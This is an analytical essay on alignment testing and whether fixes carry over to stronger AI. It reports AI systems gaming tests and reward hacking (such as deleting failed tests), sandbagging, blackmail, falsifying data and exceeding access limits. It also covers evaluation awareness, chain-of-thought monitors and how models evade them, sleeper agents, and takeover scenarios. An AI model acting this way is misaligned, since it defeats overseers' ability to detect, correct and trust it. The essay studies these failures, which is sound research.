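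He would hand the job over to AIs only slightly more capable than it requires. Weaker AIs are less likely to scheme, and people can supervise them more easily while preparing for the handover. He thinks even AIs no smarter than top experts might work more than 30 times as fast. Developers could also hand over some tasks before others, for example by letting AIs run the alignment research while people still decide strategy.

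Greenblatt guesses that, given a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over outside threats, such as a month. Getting that start is the hard part. Developers with a six-month lead could spend five months improving and testing the AIs, leaving the AIs one month to keep alignment ahead of capabilities, or they could hand over sooner to AIs they trusted less. He expects that developers will have to guess how much time the AIs will need.

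## Failures that testing does not reveal

Greenblatt wants developers to rule out scheming before they hand research over to AIs, and they can do that only with tests that a scheming AI would fail. Tests may also miss ordinary failures. Repeated testing and fixing corrects only the failures that someone notices, and some may go unnoticed until an AI is in wide use.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that researchers should concentrate on scenarios where AI can't be made safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He agrees that this process works well in most technical fields, and he thinks people will probably survive if it also works for AI. He concludes that most of the danger lies in scenarios where it fails.

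Effort doesn't necessarily do the most good where the risk is greatest. Suppose the loop has a 60% chance of working, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does and a 90% risk if it doesn't. The total risk is 39%, and 36 of those 39 percentage points come from worlds where the loop fails. But if a year of work could remove two of the three points from worlds where the loop works, or only one of the 36 from worlds where it fails, the work would reduce risk more in the worlds where it works. Even there, people still have to do the iterating. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), expects people to cope if all failures are easy to detect, but he warns that they could still fail and that this would be "particularly embarrassing".

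### How the loop breaks

Deception and fast takeoff, two of the dangers on Wentworth's list, were already well known. In a fast takeoff, AI becomes more capable so suddenly that the first system to make the jump has to be right the first time. Wentworth thinks iteration can also fail in ways that are less dramatic and happen more reliably. Training may hide a problem instead of solving it, people may not know what to look for, and they may get what they can measure instead of what they want.

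To illustrate the problem of not knowing what to look for, he imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works as promised. He puts the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. If he had, the model would have answered yes. People eventually work this out for themselves, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon in a garage.

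The model in this story doesn't lie or disobey, and the generator would pass any test of how well it generates power. Further rounds of testing would help only if the bomb problem happened to show up in one of them. Some harms also appear too slowly for testing to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test could not have revealed damage that took decades of widespread use to develop.

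An AI could suggest the questions, but Wentworth argues that people may be unable to judge what it tells them. He gives the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder, which looks to the lord like a strange ritual. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ritual lets the enemy see his defences from afar. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, even if the AIs debate in front of him. He could test the powder, but he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust. The debate experiments were more encouraging partly because the judges could check many of the critics' claims one at a time.

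Wentworth illustrates the problem of measurement with an example from Paul Christiano. If you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try different arguments and see which ones work. But you can't judge from his vote whether you helped him decide if he *should* vote for her. Wentworth thinks alignment is more like the second task, because working out what people want is a central part of the problem.

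### Can people repair the loop?

Whether the loop works depends partly on the tools people have, so it can change. Doctors could not study bacteria until they had microscopes. Similarly, somebody who can examine an AI's internal workings may detect deception that somebody who reads only its answers would miss. Research can therefore turn a hidden problem into one that developers can iterate on. Wentworth could welcome that research, since it is aimed at the places where the loop breaks, but it does weaken the idea that a failure nobody can see today can never be fixed by iteration.

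*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a longer reply from October 2025, imagines an AI called Yunna that is comparable to a team of a thousand fast-working people with an IQ of 150. Yunna is roughly corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, but it also learned some mistakes from its training examples. Its developers control how many copies run, read its reasoning, study its internal workings and set traps for it. The question is whether they could remove the remaining faults step by step.

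The author thinks that trying this with a superintelligence in view would be reckless and would probably fail, but disagrees with Wentworth that failure is certain. The essay groups his five dangers into three and guesses how likely each is to bring disaster:

- a sudden jump in ability: 25%
- deception and hidden problems: 50%
- confusion about what people want or how to measure it: 70%

If the three failures are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. They may not be independent, because a developer careful enough to notice a sudden jump is probably also better than average at catching deception. That would make the chance somewhat higher than 11%.

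Much of the author's hope depends on Yunna searching its own mind for faults and reporting them. Wentworth objected that training can reward only a report that *looks* like the result of such a search, and that faking the report may be easier than doing the search. The author compared this to teaching algebra, where a student who passes enough varied tests, with no chance to cheat, probably understands the subject.

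That is a good argument about ability, but motives are easier to fake. The same source gives an example of learning about motives. If you play the sound of running water through a speaker and a beaver builds a dam over the speaker, you learn something about what the beaver wants. But an AI, unlike the beaver, might know that it is in an experiment and could then fake its motives.

Wentworth also denied that many fields make progress despite problems like these. He thinks successful fields avoid them, for example because enough customers can recognise a bad product, while the others mostly make no progress or fake it.

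### A clean score with 20 flaws left

Suppose a new model has 100 flaws, and its developers' test can detect 80 of them. Each round of training removes half of the flaws the test still detects, rounding up.

| Round of fixing | Flaws the test detects | Flaws it cannot detect | Share of remaining flaws it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
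| 3 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| 7 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

After seven rounds, the model gets a perfect score but still has 20 flaws. The developers were right to fix the other 80, but they would be wrong to treat zero detected flaws as an estimate of how many remain. The same test that missed one flaw in five at the start now misses all of them, because the developers have removed every flaw it could find.

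Running a second test before fixing anything can help researchers estimate how many flaws the first test missed. Suppose the first test finds 80 flaws and the second finds 50, including 40 that the first also found. The first test has then caught 80% of an independent sample. If it caught the same share of all flaws, there are 100 in total. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

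The estimate is too low when the same flaws escape both tests. If the missing 20 appear only when the model thinks nobody is testing it, the first test will have found all 50 of the flaws that the second test finds. The estimated total will be 80, and the developers will believe they have found everything.

Other failures go undetected in testing because they are rare. Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that testers query a model far fewer times than its users eventually will. If a model does something terrible once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 test runs have only about a 10% chance of showing it. A hundred million uses after release would produce about a thousand cases.

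### Training against the test

The example so far assumes that training removes a flaw, but training may only hide it. Wentworth describes a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They can fix the errors, or they can stop the software from reporting them. The dashboard looks the same either way, but if the errors are only hidden, customers gradually get a worse product.

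Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback is prone to failures that testing does not reveal, because it also rewards faults that the raters overlook. This can happen even if the model is not trying to deceive them. Companies routinely reward people for hiding problems too, and Wentworth attributes humanity's survival to the difficulty of wiping out the species by accident with twentieth-century technology.

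Suppose that when the developers train on the 80 detected flaws, 90% of them disappear and the other 10% become undetectable. The score still falls to zero, but the model now has 28 hidden flaws instead of 20. That is much better than the 100 flaws it started with, but the developers can no longer study eight of the flaws they had detected. If the model instead learns to behave well whenever a situation resembles the test, the score could reach zero with all 100 flaws still there.

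Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some tests, and anything closely resembling them, out of training, as Anthropic did with the blackmail test for Opus 4.5. OpenAI built two of its tests for Astra after training had finished, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one of these, Astra worked around a warning or an access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on a test that OpenAI could not have used in training, but the remaining failures still need fixing. Even a test kept out of training loses some value if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

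### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and *r* the rate at which it misbehaves when it doesn't. If it never misbehaves while suspicious, and is equally likely to be suspicious in every kind of run, then:

*measured rate of misbehaviour = r × (1 − a)*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of its tests, its measured rate of misbehavior will be 5%. If more training makes it suspect 90% of them, the measured rate will fall to 1%, even though the model behaves no better with its users.

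In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. By the formula, that rise alone could lower the measured rate by 19%.

Anthropic had also seen awareness of being tested grow while it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Opus 4.5, it removed the training data and environments that it suspected of causing this. It did not penalise the model for mentioning tests; doing so might only have taught it not to state its suspicions. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often, but the rate rose again during training and ended at about Sonnet 4.5's level. Anthropic suspects that the rise came partly from teaching the model to consider why a user might make a request, since one possible reason is to test it.

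Counting a model's remarks misses any suspicion it doesn't express, so Anthropic also intervened inside the model:

1. Researchers gave the model some prompts that implied a test and others that implied real use, and recorded its internal activity each time.
2. They subtracted one set of recordings from the other, which left a pattern associated with being in a test.
3. They weakened that pattern while the model went through the alignment tests, to see if it behaved worse.
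4. They did the same with random patterns, because any interference can disturb a model's behaviour.

Weakening the pattern moderately increased misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5. In Opus 4.5, the increase was slight and appeared in only a few settings, and random patterns sometimes had a similar effect. Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests mattered noticeably less in the newer model, though it had not tested the two models in exactly the same way.

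Leike gives a more favourable account in *Alignment is not solved*. He says Anthropic removed one data set that had caused a lot of evaluation awareness, and that the finished model was "a lot less eval aware" and much less misaligned. His account fits the internal measurements better than it fits the model's own remarks. Neither account compares two versions of Opus 4.5 that differ only in that data set, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from removing it.

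Models still show evaluation awareness in 2026. When Anthropic suppressed it in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, according to passages quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card. Suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also protect people in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary, reports that Mythos Preview mentioned tests about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and the way the model worded them. *Claude Opus 4.8*, another commentary, notes a further rise with that model, although results from one auditing tool suggested a decrease.

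In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 adds that Mythos 5 did not always put its thoughts about tests into words.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tried to get round the problem by building its tests from 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model continue from there, while another model simulated the tools. A judge compared the simulated continuations with the originals and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect simulation.

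OpenAI found 73 serious cases of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by Astra, a fall of 53%. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. By the formula, that difference would explain a fall of about 7%. It could explain more if Astra was most suspicious in the cases where it would otherwise have misbehaved. To check for this, OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. The suspicion that the models expressed therefore accounts for little of the improvement, though suspicion they didn't express might account for more.

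Apollo Research found far more awareness of being tested when it put Astra in invented scenarios. Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 50.6% of samples at the highest setting for reasoning effort and 41.1% at the next setting down, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, given how often Astra suspected a test.

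A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly. Everything was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result is weak evidence about what it would do in a real setting. But the institute notes that other models have exceeded their limits after wrongly concluding that their surroundings were simulated, so a model that acts on such a belief is dangerous whenever the belief is false.

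### Planting a flaw and looking for it

The serious failures developers have found so far were mostly easy to recognise. Hubinger points out that the models wrote out their bad reasoning in full and that invented scenarios were enough to provoke the failures. He expects later models to hide such failures better, so he wants researchers to practise on models with planted flaws, where they can tell whether an audit has found the flaw and whether a fix has removed it.

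*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about an AI that exploits known quirks of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, to get higher scores. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of those quirks. It also exploited others that they had never rewarded, so its aim was broader than the behavior rewarded in that stage.

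Four teams who had not been told the aim then tried to discover it, and three succeeded. Those three used several methods, including searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team had access to neither the data nor the internal workings. Ordinary users and many outside testers also lack this access, which is a reason to give auditors more than chat access. But the teams studied only one model with one planted aim, and they had good reason to expect that there was something to find. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether it has a hidden aim, and would also need to have practised on models without one to know how often the methods raise false alarms.

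### Looking inside the model

Interpretability gives developers another way to find problems that a model's behaviour no longer reveals. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can get better at acting well in a test, but that it is not clear it will get better at doing so without thinking about the test. This argument is a reason for hope but not an empirical result, and a stronger model's thoughts may be harder to find for other reasons.

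In one test from the Opus 4.5 assessment, researchers fed the model false and damaging stories about Anthropic, made to look like search results. The model answered the user without mentioning them. Its answer alone didn't show whether it was protecting its developer's reputation or ignoring what it took to be an attempt to manipulate it. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested the second explanation. The researchers then had the model continue the transcript in other voices, such as an outside analyst's. It often identified the stories as fabricated, but in 12 of 30 such analyses it also objected that keeping quiet about them could count as uncooperative or deceptive.

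Internal signals can mislead too. Anthropic found a pattern in Opus 4.5 that was active when the model read about scams and fraud, but also when somebody asked it to play a human character in a harmless role-play. A developer who treated the pattern as a lie detector would get false alarms. And if developers trained a model until the pattern stopped appearing, the model might learn to deceive without activating it.

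### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Most current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Developers can have another model read it for signs of bad intentions. This is especially useful for catching sandbagging, because the result alone may look like an honest mistake.

The *Safety overview* (2026) that OpenAI published when it released Astra in September 2026 reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. This was mostly because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter and sometimes almost empty, and it could do much more than earlier models without writing down any reasoning. When Astra wrote more, the gap with Sol mostly closed, though in a few tests its stated reasons still left out what had influenced its answer.

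Astra also had more control over how it wrote its reasoning. OpenAI gave models arbitrary rules for this, and for chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rules in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. Astra sometimes succeeded in avoiding detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it gave the model that instruction, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

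OpenAI doesn't know the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant pressure on the model by grading its reasoning directly, the mistake Wentworth's argument would lead you to suspect. If that is right, developers can lose a way of seeing problems without training against it. The decline may also spread to other companies' models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which can pass their work through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning, but the experts were mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead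 work on an industry-wide standard.

OpenAI expects that similar declines in future generations would soon make it much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is looking at alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity.

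The decline also makes Astra's good results harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in simulated coding work by judging the models' chains of thought. Astra's chains of thought reveal less than Sol's, so some of the 53% fall in serious cases may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer detect.

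## Whether fixes found on weaker systems hold for stronger ones

Even a developer that had seen and fixed every failure in its current model would have worked out those fixes on a model too weak to overpower people. It would still have to rely on them for a model strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the central difficulty in aligning superintelligence, and they think slower AI progress would not remove it.

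### Before and After

Their 2025 book separates two periods, Before and After. In the Before period, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the After period, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Developers can learn from failure only in the Before period, but their methods have to work in the After period. The first critical try is the moment of crossing from Before to After.

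*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online resources, uses a co-worker called Bob to explain the difference. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him pretend dictator of your town and see if he abuses the position. But if he behaves well, you have learned little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the real job.

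Bob might not be pretending. Cold Takes describes a "King Lear problem", in which an AI sincerely behaves well while people are in control, but nobody knows whether it will continue once AIs could take control. Lear had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters while he still held the throne, so he couldn't first see how they would behave after he gave it up.

Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing it has a chance to take over, and train it not to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI researchers can fool is less capable than the one that matters. They also think that being told you have a weapon is very different from building one and understanding it in detail.

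Researchers could instead examine the AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. This would require a theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking changes as it becomes superintelligent or designs its own successors. They could not fully test the theory until an AI had that opportunity.

Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, but it fails for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. There were only slight warnings of this, such as Mercury's orbit turning by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star, and destruction if the delivery fails. Physicists who knew only Newton's theory would have had a great deal of evidence that they were ready, even though they were not.

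Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get a space probe right the first time. They attribute this to strong theories and robust tools, which they think AI researchers lack.

In his 2025 exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky used a dragon analogy to argue that slow progress would not help. In the analogy, you raise a dragon in a city, and once it grows up it will be able to defeat the army and burn the city down. You can get plenty of experience with the baby dragon, but you have to apply it to the adult without a rehearsal. If the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day, you get more practice with a young dragon but still none with an adult that you have failed to control. Having 100 dragons with different owners, growing at different speeds, doesn't help either, because at some point the dragons together can burn the city, and the plan for controlling them has to work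 the first time.

The analogy is a good answer to the claim that gradual progress removes the need for a first critical try, but it doesn't show how likely the plan is to fail.

### Which differences matter?

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that people can learn nothing about it beforehand. He complains that Yudkowsky often conflates the two. Researchers can build small-scale versions of alignment failures, including AIs that deceive the people training them, and see which remedies work.

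According to Christiano, researchers lack a clear signal of which experiments resemble the dangerous case. Nothing forces developers to find out before they build something stronger, either. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder scientifically.

Defenders of Yudkowsky call the second claim a caricature of his view. They say a rocket engineer learns a great deal from simulations and laboratory tests but still can't make many adjustments after the launch. If so, both sides agree that the earlier lessons have some value, and disagree about how much.

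Christiano guesses how far lessons from weaker systems might apply by imagining people bred for friendliness and for accepting correction. He thinks they would quite likely have those traits across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully at every stage, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. He also sees no reason why training would have to jump drastically from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training a model as it becomes more intelligent.

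Shlegeris thinks that anyone who claims a fix will stop working when AIs become able to take over should name the difference that would make it fail. He says that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. When one doesn't, such as a toaster made for American mains voltage, you can name the difference responsible.

The difference that worries him is whether the AI is working against people. A hostile AI will try to hide any problem until it can win, so people could easily think a fix had worked when the AI was only waiting. If the AI isn't hostile, he sees much less reason to expect trouble when it becomes strong enough to win. He therefore hopes to make sure that AIs aren't hostile by then, so that nobody has to control a hostile one on the first attempt.

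Kokotajlo doubts that people could be sure a fix found on a weaker system would hold for a stronger one. Carmakers crash-test nearly exact copies of the cars they sell, so the results are good evidence about real crashes. Satellites are harder to test, because engineers can't switch off gravity or wait years for each part to wear out, and many satellites fail. He thinks AI is harder to test than either, since a superintelligence will know whether an opportunity to take over is real. It is as if a satellite ran one program in tests and another in space, and the engineers could test only the first.

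Another participant objected that an AI might cooperate for years without hiding anything, then reflect on what it values and decide that it prefers a future without people. A fix that only removed deception would not prevent this.

### Six solutions and six surprises

Yudkowsky illustrated his pessimism with invented numbers. He supposed that 24 things change between the AIs whose failures people can survive and the AIs whose failures they can't. For example, the AIs might become smarter than humanity as a whole, or each generation of AIs might start to write the next.

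In Yudkowsky's scenario, half of the 24 changes have early signs, and observant researchers notice all 12. They foresee another six and deliberately produce them in experiments, but they miss the last six. A third of the solutions they have tested fail when those six occur, and everybody dies, even though the researchers were unusually good at their jobs and had prepared for three quarters of the changes.

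Yudkowsky doesn't say how many solutions there are or how they work together, and the outcome depends heavily on both. Suppose there are six, each with an independent two-thirds chance of still working on stronger systems. If people need all six, the chance of success is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. If any one is enough, the chance is 1 − (1/3)⁶, or about 99.9%.

A commenter argued for the second calculation. If several monitors look for dangerous thoughts and any of them can trigger a shutdown, a hostile AI has to get past all of them. Yudkowsky's conclusion makes more sense if each solution deals with a different danger, because a reliable lie detector won't stop an AI that sincerely misunderstands what people want. A real plan would probably cover several dangers, with more than one solution for each. With three dangers and two solutions for each, each danger has an 8/9 chance of being covered,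 and the chance of covering all three is about 70%.

The 99.9% depends on the solutions failing independently. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of a shared weakness that defeats all six at once. All six might rely on reading the AI's reasoning, for instance, and the AI might have learned to keep its plans out of it. To keep each solution's overall chance of surviving at two thirds, assume that each has a 5/6 chance when there is no shared weakness. The chance that at least one survives is then:

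*0.8 × (1 − (1/6)⁶) ≈ 80%*

Adding 60 more monitors of the same kind would leave the figure at 80%. The table gives results for other sizes of shared weakness, with each solution's own chance still at two thirds.

| Chance of a weakness that defeats all six | Success if people need all six | Success if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 15% | 90% |
| 20% | 27% | 80% |
| One in three | 67% | 67% |

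In the last row, the solutions always succeed or fail together, so six are no better than one. The middle column rises because solutions that tend to fail together also tend to succeed together.

Developers can reduce some shared weaknesses by choosing methods that rely on different assumptions. Restricting which computers an AI can reach, for example, doesn't depend on the AI being honest. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, every method shares the weakness of having been tested only on AIs with no real chance of taking over.

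The number of surprises matters as much as the number of solutions. If six equally damaging and independent surprises leave each solution a two-thirds chance of still working, a single surprise would leave it about a 93% chance. A plan that needs all six solutions would then succeed 67% of the time, instead of 9%. Shlegeris saw no reason to expect two dozen changes. If he is right that big changes tend to come one at a time, researchers could also repair their solutions after each one, as long as they survived the failure that showed a repair was needed.

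### The case for continuity

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks many such failures would be survivable. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Barak, 2025), he objects that the book divides the future too sharply. AI's capabilities have grown exponentially but continuously, so he expects many intermediate steps. In cybersecurity, for example, AI might reach the 2025 level of a top expert, then of a top hacking team, and only later of the most capable country.

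Barak also changes the story about Bob so that there are many generations of Bobs, and people give them real work. An early Bob might be an intern, a later one might manage a team, and eventually one might be the actual mayor of a town and then govern a province. For the book's scenario to happen, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. He finds this highly unlikely and expects failures of increasing size long before one that could kill everyone.

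He believes that current alignment methods will not scale and that researchers need to develop new ones, so he isn't claiming that AI will be safe by default. If people fail, he expects that they will have had many chances and failed at each one.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of an AI called Sable that develops its own goals during a 16-hour run on 200,000 processors. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment technique would work one day and completely fail after such a run. A reader replied that methods that work at a small scale often fail at a larger one, and that models can look good under light training but learn to exploit their reward under heavier training. Barak agreed that things can get worse with scale, but he thought developers could observe this.

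Google DeepMind makes a similar assumption in its safety plan. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, rely on "approximate continuity". By this they mean that AI's general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, increase fairly gradually. They draw two conclusions:

- Developers can test their methods repeatedly and find mistaken assumptions that show up only as capabilities improve.
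- The methods don't have to work on arbitrarily capable AI. Developers can plan for the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems until later.

The assumption is that AI improves in small steps relative to inputs, not calendar time. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will speed up its own development, in which case the steps could stay small but come almost immediately after one another. They hope to keep up by having AI take on more of the safety work.

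Google's plan covers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. The assumption therefore supports retesting each new model, but doesn't imply that a fix found today will hold for superintelligence. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary that agrees with several of the plan's other assumptions, calls this one "scary as all hell". If it is false, developers may never get the chance to retest.

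### A gradual cause with a sudden effect

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that people still have to generalise from failures they can observe to failures that kill the observer, even if AI moves continuously from one to the other. Gradual changes can have abrupt results. If 100 people have a disease and each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies out, with about 12 new cases in the twentieth round of infection. If each infects 1.1 others, the outbreak keeps growing, with about 670 new cases in that round.

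An AI's decision to attempt a takeover could have a similar threshold. A reader of Barak's review imagined an AI whose chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act when it believes the chance has reached 23%. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days. If they can fool it into believing its chance is five points higher than it is, it acts on day 18, and they get to study a real attempt at an 18% risk of losing control permanently. If the AI waits for 99% instead, the same trick produces an attempt with a 94% chance of success.

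Barak replied that this treats the AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over. With many copies and several companies, some attempts would probably fail and reveal the problem.

Greenblatt thought Barak was probably right that researchers could study scheming in advance, but he described how this might go badly. If AIs learn to hide their scheming reliably long before they can take over, researchers can study only weaker AIs that can't yet do so. The most informative of these would be the ones that can almost hide it reliably, but they are already hard to catch. If one seems to stop misbehaving after a fix, researchers can't tell whether the fix worked or the AI became slightly better at hiding.

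Even a fix that carries over perfectly may not be enough. Another of Barak's readers described a weak AI whose aims differ slightly from people's. It does mostly useful work, because it can't achieve much without people's help. A far stronger AI with the same small difference might achieve its aims better by getting rid of people. Developers would then need the stronger model to be better aligned than the weaker one.

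### Blackmail and cheating across generations

A review in Lawfare says Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled, including what happens before the first superhuman AI arrives. Successive generations of models provide some evidence. Anthropic's fix for blackmail has lasted, since its newer models still score perfectly on the blackmail test. Reward hacking has been much more persistent.

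In the 2025 exchange, Yudkowsky pointed out that Anthropic's Sonnet was deleting tests its code had failed instead of fixing the code, and took this as proof that existing techniques were already failing. Shlegeris replied that many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted reward hacking for years, so it was a poor example of a surprise caused by greater capability. Shlegeris's side also noted that reward hacking seemed to have declined even as models improved, citing a graph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.

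Shlegeris also considered a case in which developers found techniques that worked well against reward hacking, and kept checking them as models slowly improved to the point where they could replace AI researchers. He thought it pretty likely that the techniques would then work for another tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), provided the researchers were careful.

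The first part of that condition proved hard to meet. A later commenter on the exchange argued that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were much more prone to reward hacking than their predecessors, and better at it. In June 2026, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower, a gap of more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Developers had known about this kind of cheating since at least early 2025, and it was still common enough to prevent outside testers from measuring what the model could do.

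Blackmail and reward hacking probably differ because of what training rewards. Ordinary training tasks don't reward blackmail. But whenever a grading program has a loophole, training rewards the model for using it, and a more capable model can find loopholes that its predecessor missed. A fix for reward hacking may therefore need updating with each generation.

This explanation is inferred from two cases at different companies. Anthropic fixed the blackmail, while Sol is OpenAI's model, so some of the contrast may come from how the companies train their models. The blackmail fix also did not pass from one model to the next by itself, because Anthropic trains each new model. The record is therefore evidence that Anthropic's way of training still works, but not that good behaviour survives without it.

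A sudden improvement in alignment could also be misleading. One participant in the 2025 exchange would not be surprised if a future model worked out what people want to see, including the errors they expect, and alignment then looked like an amazing success.

### Trying a fix on a larger model

Researchers can test transfer more directly by developing a fix on a small model and applying it to a larger one. The results so far are mixed. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents designed also worked on somewhat larger models, but one of Wen and colleagues' best methods did almost nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.

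*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment on models with secret instructions, found that the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so the result doesn't show that such behaviour would arise by itself. But it suggests that, when the problem is deception, a method could look adequate on a small model and fail on a larger one.

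Shlegeris suggested another test. Researchers can deliberately make the reward signal worse, so that a current model can exploit it as easily as a future model might exploit a good one, and then see which remedies stop the exploitation. He expected the results to carry over to the next level of capability, especially if none of the AIs involved was trying to sabotage the experiments.

He also described evidence that would make him more pessimistic. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. If something equally strange appeared with every tenfold increase in effective compute, and researchers could not find it when they went back and looked in weaker models, he would start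 to expect more such surprises. He thought researchers could have discovered most of the known surprises much earlier.

Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't matter what researchers could have discovered if they didn't discover it in time. Researchers could test both views by recording, for each new failure, whether older models also had it and whether anyone had predicted it. If older models usually had the failures, Shlegeris is right that weaker systems contain the necessary evidence, and if hardly anyone had predicted them, Yudkowsky is right that people tend to miss that evidence.

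None of these tests involved an AI that could overpower humanity, and more successes would not make up for that. Suppose a fix has held for eight generations of models. A simple rule for estimating the chance that it holds for a ninth is to add one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, which gives (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. The rule assumes that the ninth model is like the other eight, but if it is the first that could take over, it differs from them in the respect that people disagree about.

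Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that this difference matters, and that the fix has a 20% chance of holding if it does and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Your overall estimate should then be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%. If the fix had held for 100 generations instead of eight, the estimate would rise only to about 60%. To raise it much further, you would need evidence about whether the difference matters, which more successes on weaker models can't provide.

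Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change his critics' expectations. One critic said he would think the world much saner if models almost never failed alignment tests that were within their abilities, or if humans completely understood GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model from 2019. But he said neither would be likely to change his overall view.

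## Whether developers stop to fix what they find

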